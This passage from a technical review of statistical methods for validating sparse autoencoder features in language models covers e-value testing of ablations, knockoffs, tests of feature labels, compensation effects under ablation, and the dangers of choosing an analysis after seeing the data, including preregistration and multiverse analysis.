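Knockoffs test for a statistical link between a feature and a label without changing the model. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, an ICML 2026 workshop poster, instead tests latents by ablation, removing a latent's contribution to the activations while the model runs. Each test compares paired runs with and without the ablation, and the results feed into an e-value for each latent.

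An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) describes several ways to get one, including betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, and the e-value is the gambler's wealth in dollars. Under the null hypothesis, that wealth averages at most $1, so the chance of holding $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. An e-value of 20 is therefore at least as strong evidence against the null hypothesis as a p-value of 0.05.

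Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses bets of this kind to evaluate interventions on neural networks. To adapt the idea to a single latent, let D_t be the drop in the model's score for the correct answer when the researcher ablates the latent on prompt t, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. After n prompts the wealth is

E_n = (1 + λ₁D₁)(1 + λ₂D₂) … (1 + λ_nD_n)

where each stake λ_t is between 0 and 1 and the researcher sets it before seeing D_t. If ablation does not lower the score on average, every factor averages at most 1, and so does the product. If ablation lowers the score by 0.2 on every prompt and the stake is always 0.5, the wealth grows by 10% per prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts.

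Rechecking a p-value as data arrive produces false positives, a problem called the look-elsewhen effect. Betting avoids it because no rule for when to stop makes a fair game profitable on average. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An e-process is a sequence of e-values that stays valid no matter when the researcher stops.

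To choose among m latents, Khera uses the e-BH procedure. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(kq), and selects the top k latents. The procedure is Benjamini-Hochberg applied to the reciprocals of the e-values, but Wang and Ramdas proved that it controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the e-values.

If the procedure selects k latents, each selected latent has an e-value e of at least m/(kq), so 1/k ≤ qe/m. Each false selection adds 1/k to the share of selections that are false, so that share is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all latents with no effect. There are at most m of these latents, and each of their e-values averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most q. The e-values don't need to be independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

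Tests on latents are likely to be dependent, since many latents overlap and the researcher ablates them on the same prompts. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), the false discovery rate of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its target under the worst dependence by a factor of up to about the natural logarithm of m, the number of hypotheses tested. For 89 latents, that factor is about 4.5.

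This protection reduces statistical power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often produces far fewer false discoveries than its target allows, and so misses real effects. Wang and Ramdas say that p-values usually detect more when their assumptions hold. The loss is especially large when an existing p-value is converted into an e-value. With one conversion, P^(−1/2) − 1, a p-value must be about 0.0023 to give an e-value of 20.

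### When stopping early is safe

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that an e-process built for one latent is valid if the decision to stop depends only on that latent's own results. When e-BH is used to test several latents, the decision depends on all their results, so the false discovery rate guarantee can fail if one latent's results reveal something about another's future results.

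Suppose a researcher ablates latent A on 500 prompts, then does the same with latent B. If the two latents tend to have similar effects, the researcher can use A's results to predict which upcoming prompts will give strong results for B, and stop testing B at a favourable point. Wang and colleagues show that this problem does not arise if each round's results depend on earlier rounds only through the conditions chosen for that round. Ablation tests should meet this requirement if the researcher draws prompts independently and tests every latent on each prompt before drawing the next.

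A separate problem arises when researchers choose prompts in response to earlier results, because the average describes a different set of prompts from the one the claim is about. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to results from prompts or interventions that the researcher deliberately sampled more often. The correction works only if the researcher first declares the distribution that the claim covers.

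### Six latents out of 89

Khera first ran the procedure on a synthetic task with known answers. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, it made no false selections in any of ten runs, and it found more of the latents with large effects than of those with small ones. The lack of false selections fits both the guarantee and the tendency of e-BH to be stricter than its target. Ten runs with no errors cannot show how close to 5% the rate would get in a harder case.

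The test on a real model used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The procedure selected six of 89 candidate latents at the 5% target, so the sixth-largest e-value must have been at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. In the example with steady growth of 10% per prompt, reaching that value would take 60 prompts instead of 32.

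Khera reports that five of the six have published interpretations that match the structure of the task. The guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, and it would fail if someone had picked them for their large ablation effects on the same prompts, because the bets would then be based on results already seen.

Knockoffs with a normal approximation selected nothing from the same data, but the comparison with ablation is uneven because the numerator in the knockoff formula is never less than 1. At a target of 5%, knockoffs must therefore select at least 20 latents or none, and at 10%, at least ten or none. If only six of the 89 latents mattered, knockoffs could not have selected just those six at either target, however strong their signals. The two methods also test different hypotheses, so they could disagree without either being wrong.

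### Earlier tests on inputs, and tests on texts

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) anticipated both approaches in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. They tested parts of the input, such as a region of an image, by replacing each part with a plausible alternative from a generative model and checking whether the original gave an unusually high output. In a photograph of two impalas, the classifier gave "impala" a probability of 0.904. Replacing the animal on the left barely changed this, but replacing the one on the right reduced it to 0.307. LIME, a popular explanation method, had highlighted the animal on the left.

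One version of their test draws many replacements for each part, computes a p-value with the same formula as a permutation test, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg. A faster version draws a single replacement and sets its threshold with the knockoff formula. Its guarantee holds fully only when the test statistics are independent. For several independent images with up to N parts each, the proven limit on the false discovery rate is N times the target. With 20 parts and a target of 5%, that limit is 100%, so it gives no protection. In their simulations, both versions still kept the false discovery rate within the target.

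Burns and colleagues also explain why ordinary knockoffs don't suit a model's own output. A neural network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so changing any input changes the output at least slightly. The null hypothesis that an input carries no information about the output, given the other inputs, is then false for every input, and a test with enough data would select them all. The knockoff study of sentiment avoids this by using human labels instead of the model's output. Its selections therefore show which latents carry information about sentiment in the text, but Pythia-70M may not use any of them.

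*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) makes claims only about the texts it analyzes. Its method is for social scientists who want to know, for example, which ideas an experiment made more common in people's written answers. The method runs each answer through a language model and records a 1 for every latent that is active on any token and a 0 for every other latent. It then compares how often each latent appears in the treated and control groups' answers.

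Carlson's method tests tens of thousands of latents or more on hundreds or thousands of texts, without filtering the latents or using a normal approximation to their activations. It limits the chance of k or more false positives, for a small k that the researcher chooses, instead of the false discovery rate. If k is 5 and the limit is 5%, a list of 100 discoveries has fewer than five false ones with 95% confidence. But a list of four could be entirely false and still meet that limit. The guarantee allows any dependence between latents, but it is asymptotic, so it is only approximate for a real dataset.

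Carlson suggests that researchers register their choice of autoencoder in advance, so they cannot try several and report only the best. Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, address a related problem in experiments, where one real effect can spread across many latents. Their procedure tests latents recursively, dividing the data according to the effects it has already found.

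### What counts as a false discovery

The table compares the null hypotheses. A "5% false discovery rate" limits a different kind of mistake in each row where it appears.

| Method | Null hypothesis for one candidate | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs on latents, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* | It carries no information about the human label, given the other latents in the test | False discovery rate |
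| Ablation with e-BH, Khera | Ablating it does not harm the behaviour | False discovery rate |
| Replacing parts of an input, Burns and colleagues | The output is no higher than it would be with a plausible replacement | False discovery rate |
| Frequencies of latents in texts, Carlson | It is equally common in both groups of texts | Chance of k or more false positives |

One of these hypotheses can be true of a latent while another is false. Suppose latents A and B always have equal activations, and later layers read only B. Both are correlated with the model's output. Knockoffs would count either as a false discovery, because each adds no information about the output once the other is known. Ablating B would change the output, but ablating A would not. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) contains the example adapted here. It also proves,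 more generally, that if an intervention pushes activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts, data from those prompts are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Guo and colleagues compared latents' statistical association with their steering effects in four language models on eleven simple tasks, such as naming a country's language. They selected latents using a statistical importance score and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so their lists had a stated false discovery rate for association. Within these lists, the highest-scoring latent had the largest steering effect in only 3 of 28 cases. A gradient-based estimate, which directly approximates the effect of an intervention, ranked that latent first in 16 cases.

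In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Association can still help in choosing interventions. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, sets of latents selected by the importance score had a larger average ablation effect than sets selected by gradients.

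Ablation can also miss a feature when other features do the same job. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in the indirect object task. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits on average, on prompts where that name was the answer. But with fifteen such latents ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. These latents would pass a test that scores the model's preference, but might all fail one that counts correct answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that ablating a latent linked to errors on the same task did not change the outcome, which could mean that the latent has no role or that several latents share the work. That latent was the strongest in only one of five sets of prompts.

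The objection that Burns and colleagues raise against ordinary knockoffs also applies in part to ablation. Removing an active latent nearly always changes the output a little, so its average effect is almost never exactly zero. Given enough prompts, an e-process will select any latent whose removal lowers the score even slightly. A researcher can avoid this by stating the smallest drop that matters, δ, and betting on D_t − δ instead of D_t. The null hypothesis is then that the average drop is no larger than δ.

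Another option is to compare each latent with a similar one. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single token and compared them with randomly chosen latents from the same autoencoder whose average activation was within a factor of two of theirs. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, ablating the single-token latents significantly lowered the model's score for that token in all eight combinations of model and autoencoder.

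## Testing whether a selected feature does what its label says

The procedures in the previous section select latents but don't test the labels researchers give them. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages where it is most active, or by asking a language model to read them. The label can be wrong even if the latent has passed every correction, just as several probes for truth turned out to track compliance with instructions.

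### A significant latent with a doubtful name

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied how small chat models answer questions about themselves. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a soup recipe, and collected 100 answers to each. About 82% of the introspective answers used at least one of eight words, including "consciousness", "existence" and "reality", compared with 0.3% of the practical answers.

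To find latents linked to this vocabulary, they subtracted each latent's average activation over the practical answers from its average over the introspective answers that used these words. The largest difference among about 32,000 latents was 31.55. In a permutation test on the maximum, the largest difference averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles and never reached 31.55, so the global p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

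The shuffles treated all the answers as interchangeable, although the 100 answers to each prompt share a topic. Shuffling whole prompts would produce larger chance differences, but a gap this wide may well exceed them. The bigger limitation is that the result shows only that some latent distinguishes text about consciousness from soup recipes, which there was little reason to doubt. It doesn't show which label fits that latent.

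The latent that scored 31.55 was also not the main one in the steering experiments. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked latents by a combined score that also compared introspective answers with and without the philosophical words, and this latent came 15th. The top-ranked latent had a difference of 11.87, still far above the shuffled maxima, whose 95% range ended at 3.34.

Three models were each steered with their top-ranked latent. The table shows how many of each model's answers used words from that model's list of characteristic words.

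| Model | Introspective answers, before and after subtracting the latent | Practical answers, before and after adding the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% → 9% | 0% → 53–73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% → 17% | Text broke down first |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% → 40% | 0% → 50–80% |

These latents clearly affect vocabulary. The Llama result is the most convincing because the steered practical answers were slightly more varied in wording than normal ones. On Qwen, variety fell to 0.39 of its usual level, so the words were appearing in repetitive text.

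Another high-ranking Qwen latent was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers that opened with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The latent stayed among the top 50 in all 500 random resamplings of the answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it while asking eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers at each steering strength. These strengths can be compared with the average length of the activations at this layer, which is about 1,577.

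| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers free of heavy repetition | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

If the latent produced disclaimers, adding more of it should have kept the disclaimer rate high. At a strength of +500, the rate fell to 34.4%, and the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Seven out of eight answers at that strength were repetitive, although a standard detector for looping text flagged none of them. Broken text may contain few disclaimers whatever the latent represents, so this result is only weak evidence against the label.

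The label may have been a poor fit from the start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed a language model the four answers with the highest activation, without telling it where the answers came from. Two separate runs described the latent as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If that description is right, a contemplative voice at +500 is roughly what one would expect.

The text stayed coherent in a similar test on Gemma. Subtracting 200 units of a latent with a disclaimer label reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But the share of answers written as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which would not be expected from the label, so the label seems incomplete rather than wrong.

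Neither case shows how common misnamed latents are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the top 50 Qwen latents with a rule they had fixed in advance, using 12,000 answers. The rule flagged one latent, whose steered answers were strings of words separated by commas. It could not have flagged the disclaimer latent, because it required a latent's characteristic words to become rarer, and in that case they became more common. It also rejected any text to which the unsteered model assigned low probability, which favours predictable repetition over a real change of voice.

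### Three acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests hundreds of labels instead of a few. It separates three rates that describe how well a test supports a claim:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of candidates known to lack the claimed property that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that the test accepts.
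- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass an independent test of something the claim implies.

A test that rejects everything achieves the ideal null acceptance rate of zero, so that rate means little without the positive acceptance rate. The consequence agreement rate depends on both the candidates and the quality of the independent test.

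The paper's example of a high null acceptance rate uses linear CKA, a popular measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. The researchers fitted a map from one Pythia model's activations to another's, then rotated it at random. R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, meaning the rotated map predicted the second model's activations worse than a constant would. CKA stayed at 0.61 because its formula doesn't include the map, so more data wouldn't lower it. A test that accepted a map if either R² or CKA exceeded 0.5 passed 12 of 20 nulls. The researchers then changed the first model's activations, carried the change through the map to the second model, and compared the effects on the two outputs. This test rejected all the nulls and accepted the real map in all four pairings of models and layers.

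For sparse autoencoders, the null acceptance rate was zero, but many labels still lacked support. The researchers trained an autoencoder on each of two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. They divided 1,200 passages from Wikipedia into three separate sets, using 60% to train the autoencoders, 20% to name the latents and 20% to test the names. Each latent's concept was the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active:

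enrichment = P(token | latent active) / P(token)

If "York" is the next token at 1 in 1,000 positions overall but at 1 in 50 when a latent is active, the enrichment is 20. Any latent with an enrichment above 4 passed the test.

Each autoencoder had four nulls: a random direction, a real latent's direction with its entries shuffled, a noisy copy of that latent's direction, and a latent that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16 nulls. According to the paper, this proves little because none of them scored above 1.2. Even the noisy copies scored between 1.0 and 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the originals.

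The independent test was ablation. The researchers removed a latent's contribution on the third set of passages and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased at positions where the concept came next (ΔL_C) and at all other positions (ΔL_¬C). The ablation score is

S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference. They counted a label as supported if S_f exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive, meaning that removing the latent harmed predictions of its concept in particular. As controls, they used latents from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different concepts, and tested them on the selected latent's concept.

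They took the 150 most enriched latents from each autoencoder and could test 405 of the 600. Ablation supported 45% of these labels, compared with 0.5% for the matched controls (95% confidence interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). The control rate is slightly low because a majority of each label's three controls had to pass. With one control per label, the rate was 2%, close to the 2.5% expected to exceed 1.96 by chance, and the difference was still 43 percentage points.

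Most of the untested latents had concepts too rare in the third set to test. For 118 of them, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared in only one article of the second set and nowhere in the third. Counting every latent with too rare a concept as unsupported would lower the rate from 0.45 to 0.31. The researchers had fixed their main comparison in advance but made seven changes after the first run. That run had given 0.46 against 0.07, and the changes affected the controls more than the main figure.

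### What the unsupported labels could mean

The 55% of labels without support could be wrong, or the ablation test could have missed real effects. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers ran it on directions that should affect each concept. They took the gradient of the concept token's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that score fastest, and ablated it the same way as a latent.

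| Autoencoder | Labels supported | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions across both layers and supported 40% of the labels. If it were equally sensitive to latents, the true share of correct labels would be about 0.40/0.90, or 44%, so missed detections would explain few of the failures. But gradient directions are easy to detect because the researchers chose them for their effect on the concept, and the test is more likely to miss latents with weaker effects.

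The positive controls failed on Pythia-410M. In layer 8, ablating the gradient direction usually harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept, so the 7% detection rate is a poor measure of the test's sensitivity. Because that sensitivity is unknown, many unsupported labels could still describe real effects.

The researchers also tried activating each latent at positions where it was normally inactive. This improved predictions of the latent's concept enough to support 65% of the labels, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the labels. The activation test had no matched controls and was not the planned measure, so some of its successes may be spurious. It also tests a different claim, because activating a latent can promote a word even if the model doesn't depend on that latent to predict it.

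### Why association and intervention disagree

Enrichment comes from watching the model process ordinary text, while ablation changes the model as it runs. Guo and colleagues, whose work on steering appeared in the previous section, derive exactly how far two predictions of an intervention's effect can differ. One, ρ, comes from a linear probe that relates the output to the activations across natural prompts. The other, α, uses the model's gradients:

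α = average of Δ(**H**) · ∇F(**H**)

Here **H** is the activations, Δ(**H**) is the change the intervention makes to them, F is the output (the log-probability of the correct answer), and ∇F is its gradient. For a small change, α is the intervention's average effect. Their main theorem splits the difference between the predictions into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's response at each prompt. The term c arises because other activations change along with the latent in natural text, but an intervention changes only what the researcher chooses. In the previous section's example, where later layers read only one of two equal latents, c makes a probe on the other latent predict an effect. The term e covers interventions whose size varies with the model's sensitivity across prompts, as can happen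 when a researcher ablates a latent that is rarely active.

In experiments on four models, α was typically only 3 to 5% of the size of the probe's prediction for the same steering direction when latents were selected by a statistical importance score. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

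The probe's record looks worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones, so it predicted no effect from ablating them. Averaging over token positions fixed most of this problem, but the probes still overestimated effect sizes.

Gradients take one backward pass per prompt, so they are a quick way to choose latents to test. They become unreliable for large interventions, such as steering at five times a latent's maximum activation. Because they estimate the effect of an ablation, they also cannot correct for ways in which ablation itself is misleading.

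### How ablation can mislead

When a researcher removes one component of a model, the remaining components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer caused another to make up part of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate for ablated individual attention heads across ordinary text, but that this compensation is imperfect and noisy.

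*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that much of this compensation is present before the ablation. Suppose one component adds 5 points to an answer's score, and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 points and ablation understates the first component's contribution.

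They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. They modelled each later unit's contribution as a straight line:

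E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units linked to words for truth and falsity, so the share of opposing units may differ elsewhere.

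Standard ablation methods also differ in how much signal they remove. Setting a neuron to zero removes a different amount than setting it to its average, and both amounts change from prompt to prompt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output metric and the reference data as choices that affect an ablation's result and that researchers often leave unstated.

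The steering experiments on Qwen are another example of latents sharing a role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the model could still write recipes when they suppressed any one of three latents at moderate strength. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers contained invented codes in place of content. When they suppressed other sets of three latents, matched for the size of the disturbance, none of 360 answers did.

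Compensation and shared roles mostly hide real effects, so they are reasons not to treat an unsupported label as refuted. Pushing the model into an unusual state can instead create effects that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless but sometimes activates pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use. Researchers disagree about how often this happens when they patch a subspace.

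In the Pythia experiment, ablation supported 45% of the labels. General disruption cannot explain this result, because removing equally active latents as matched controls almost never harmed predictions of the same concept. However, the controls don't rule out an unnatural pathway specific to the selected latent.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could recognise when an intervention changes a model's answer through a hidden pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure that these were inactive on every test prompt. They then intervened to change the model's answer, for instance from "he" to "she", and switched the hidden pathways off to see which successful changes depended on them. The distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural activations did not reveal which changes did. On the pronoun task,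 the altered activations tended to be closer to natural ones when the change depended on a hidden pathway.

A better check was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see how much of the new answer disappeared. This check identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

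In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, but that method searched for directions that changed the answer while avoiding the ones the model normally uses. Liu and Chen tested patching, steering and trained interventions but not ablation of single latents, so the rate for that is unknown.

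## Analysis choices made after seeing the data

Researchers often settle the details of an ablation, such as the replacement value and the output metric, after seeing some results. Even if they correct for every test they ran, the correction cannot account for the tests they would have run if the data had looked different.

### One reported test, many possible ones

Suppose a researcher plots a latent's average activation on true and false statements at eight token positions, sees the widest gap at the fifth, and tests the difference there. If the latent has no link to truth and the positions are independent, this procedure gives p < 0.05 about 34% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34. The researcher ran only one test and reported it, so there are no unreported results.

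The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013. Let φ(y) be the analysis a researcher chooses after seeing the data y, and let T be the test statistic. The reported p-value is the probability, if there is nothing to find, that new data y′ would give

T(y′; φ(y)) ≥ T(y; φ(y)).

This treats the analysis as fixed. With different data the researcher would have chosen a different analysis, so the relevant event is

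T(y′; φ(y′)) ≥ T(y; φ(y)).

If φ is an explicit rule, such as "test the position with the widest gap", the researcher can apply it to every shuffle in a permutation test and get a valid p-value. The researcher can't do this when φ is their own judgement, because nobody knows what they would have chosen for other data.

Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Maziarz describes a 2011 simulation by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* Their simulated researcher could switch between two outcome measures, add more observations, adjust for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Together, these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

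Experiments on language models offer many more choices, and each is easy to try. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in language models under 2,430 specifications. These varied the model family, the system prompt, the question, the size and delivery of the anchor, and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed anchoring and present them as evidence that it generalises.

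Some of that range may reflect real differences. A distant anchor could have a different effect from a nearby one, and a study that reported both would be describing two separate effects. But a reader who saw only the three chosen models couldn't know that the other specifications gave different results.

### The winner's curse

Choosing an analysis by its results also exaggerates effects that are real. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a truth probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 0.60. The researcher tests each probe on 200 statements, so the standard error of each score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 0.035. The largest of 32 independent normal variables is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so

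expected best score ≈ 0.60 + 2.07 × 0.035 ≈ 0.67.

The researcher would report an accuracy of 67% at one particular layer, although every layer is equally good and the true figure is 60%. This kind of overestimate is called the winner's curse. Correcting the p-value doesn't remove it, because the probe does detect something and a score of 67% is still far above chance after a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers.

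The excess is smaller when the probes make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would halve to about 0.036. More data also reduces it, but slowly. With independent scores, getting it below 0.01 would take about 10,300 statements per layer.

A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. The latent in the earlier example, whose test statistic averages four standard errors, passes a Bonferroni threshold of 4.67 only when chance raises the statistic. When it passes, the statistic averages about 5.3, which overestimates the effect by about a third.

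Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. The remedy is to score the chosen probe on a fresh test set. The chosen layer scored highest because of luck specific to the first 200 statements, so its expected score on 200 new ones is 0.60. The standard error is still 0.035, so a single retest could easily give 0.56 or 0.64, but the score is no longer biased upwards. A fall from 0.67 to 0.60 is expected for a sound probe and doesn't mean the finding failed to replicate.

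A researcher can split the data at the start, so that the layer is chosen on different examples from those used for the final score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided each set of 1,500 examples into 1,050 for finding circuits, 225 for choosing a threshold and 225 for the reported scores. Splitting leaves fewer examples for each step.

A researcher can use a test set as fresh data only once. Changing the probe after a disappointing score and testing again on the same statements makes the test set part of the search. If five independent attempts each had a true accuracy of 0.60, the best would score about 0.64 on average. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied decision rules written by a language model and used a software counter to ensure that they scored each promoted rule on the held-out data exactly once.

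Vaccaro points out that this remedy is often missing from experiments that treat a model as the participant. These experiments have no test set to hold back because the experiment is itself the evaluation, and researchers usually write the prompts specially for it. They could still write new prompts for a final run, but that run would keep any model, outcome measure or rule for handling refusals that they had already chosen for its effect on the result.

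### Committing to an analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting the data. This makes φ a constant, because the researcher will run the same analysis whatever the data look like. The ordinary p-value is then valid again. Researchers can still explore the data, as long as they label that work as exploration.

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers would record the exact model version, the text generation settings, the full wording of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rule for excluding malformed answers or refusals. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried in pilot work. Researchers who register a prompt after testing fifteen versions may have chosen it because it produced the expected pattern, and registering it does not undo that selection.

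Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Maziarz considers the evidence mixed. According to his review, about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report every planned hypothesis, and a comparison of 300 psychology papers with their plans found frequent undisclosed deviations. Another study followed researchers through a clinical trial and found that they made some decisions without noticing any alternative, so they could not have registered those decisions in advance. In economics, however, preregistration appeared to reduce selective analysis when the plan was detailed enough.

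Maziarz's main objection to preregistration, in a paper accepted for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, applies even when researchers follow a perfect plan exactly. He argues that because journals reward results that differ from the existing literature, and small, defensible changes in design often change the results, researchers have a reason to register whichever design is most likely to give a novel answer. He calls this practice pre-hacking. For example, a drug usually looks better against a sugar pill than against a placebo that imitates its side effects, and a team that knows this can register a comparison with the sugar pill.

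Each study would then have an accurate p-value, but the literature would still amount to a search across many tests. If 20 teams tested an effect that doesn't exist, we would expect one of them to find it at the 0.05 level, even if they all registered the same design. Maziarz expects the results to conflict more when the designs differ. He doesn't measure how common pre-hacking is, and readers can at least see from a public register how many teams tried. But the argument applies easily to hidden features. A researcher who knows from earlier papers which metric favours late layers can register that metric and follow the plan exactly.

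A registered protocol can also be wrong, and Chen and colleagues describe three projects in which they had to repair one. In one project, a simulated market had 20 workers who each needed a payment of at least 3, or 60 in total, but the budget was 50. No payment scheme could work, so a language model asked to design one would have failed every time. They noticed this in a trial run and raised the budget to 100. Without the trial run, they might have reported that language models cannot design payment schemes. In another project, a bug gave every candidate the same score without producing an error message.

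The first two repairs came before data collection. The third came after a program crashed, when 37 pairs of test cases were already complete. Chen and colleagues extended a rule for redrawing unusable cases and confirmed that all 37 pairs met the requirement that had caused the crash. They published the check so that readers could rerun it. None of the repairs changed a criterion for success. However, all three examples come from their own research programme, and they acknowledge that they chose the new budget by judgement, not by a rule fixed in advance.

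### Running every defensible analysis

A researcher who cannot justify one specification over the others can run all of them in a multiverse analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) defines a multiverse as a finite set of complete analysis paths that address the same question. The researcher reports how the answer varies across the set, for instance as a range from the smallest estimate to the largest. Unlike preregistration, which fixes one choice in advance, this shows how much the choice affects the answer.

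All the specifications must estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise the variation in results may reflect different questions instead of uncertainty about one answer. The specifications are also not a random sample of what analysts do, so 70% agreement among them doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the conclusion is right, or that 70% of researchers would reach it. Saraceno and Calcagnì add that some combinations of individually reasonable choices may be invalid or redundant and should be excluded.

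### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuits. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how those systems work, and a circuit could serve as evidence. Mahale therefore asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, in which the model must name the person who receives something. Its computational graph has 32,491 edges, or connections between components, and a circuit is a subset of them. Mahale varied seven choices:

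- the objective used to find the circuit (seven options);
- the replacement for removed activations (seven);
- the altered prompts that supply some of those replacements (four);
- the metric for judging the circuit (four);
- the threshold that sets its size (three);
- the prompt format (two);
- the random seed that selects the prompts (five).

Every option came from a published implementation. One objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 (52.3%) produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced one.

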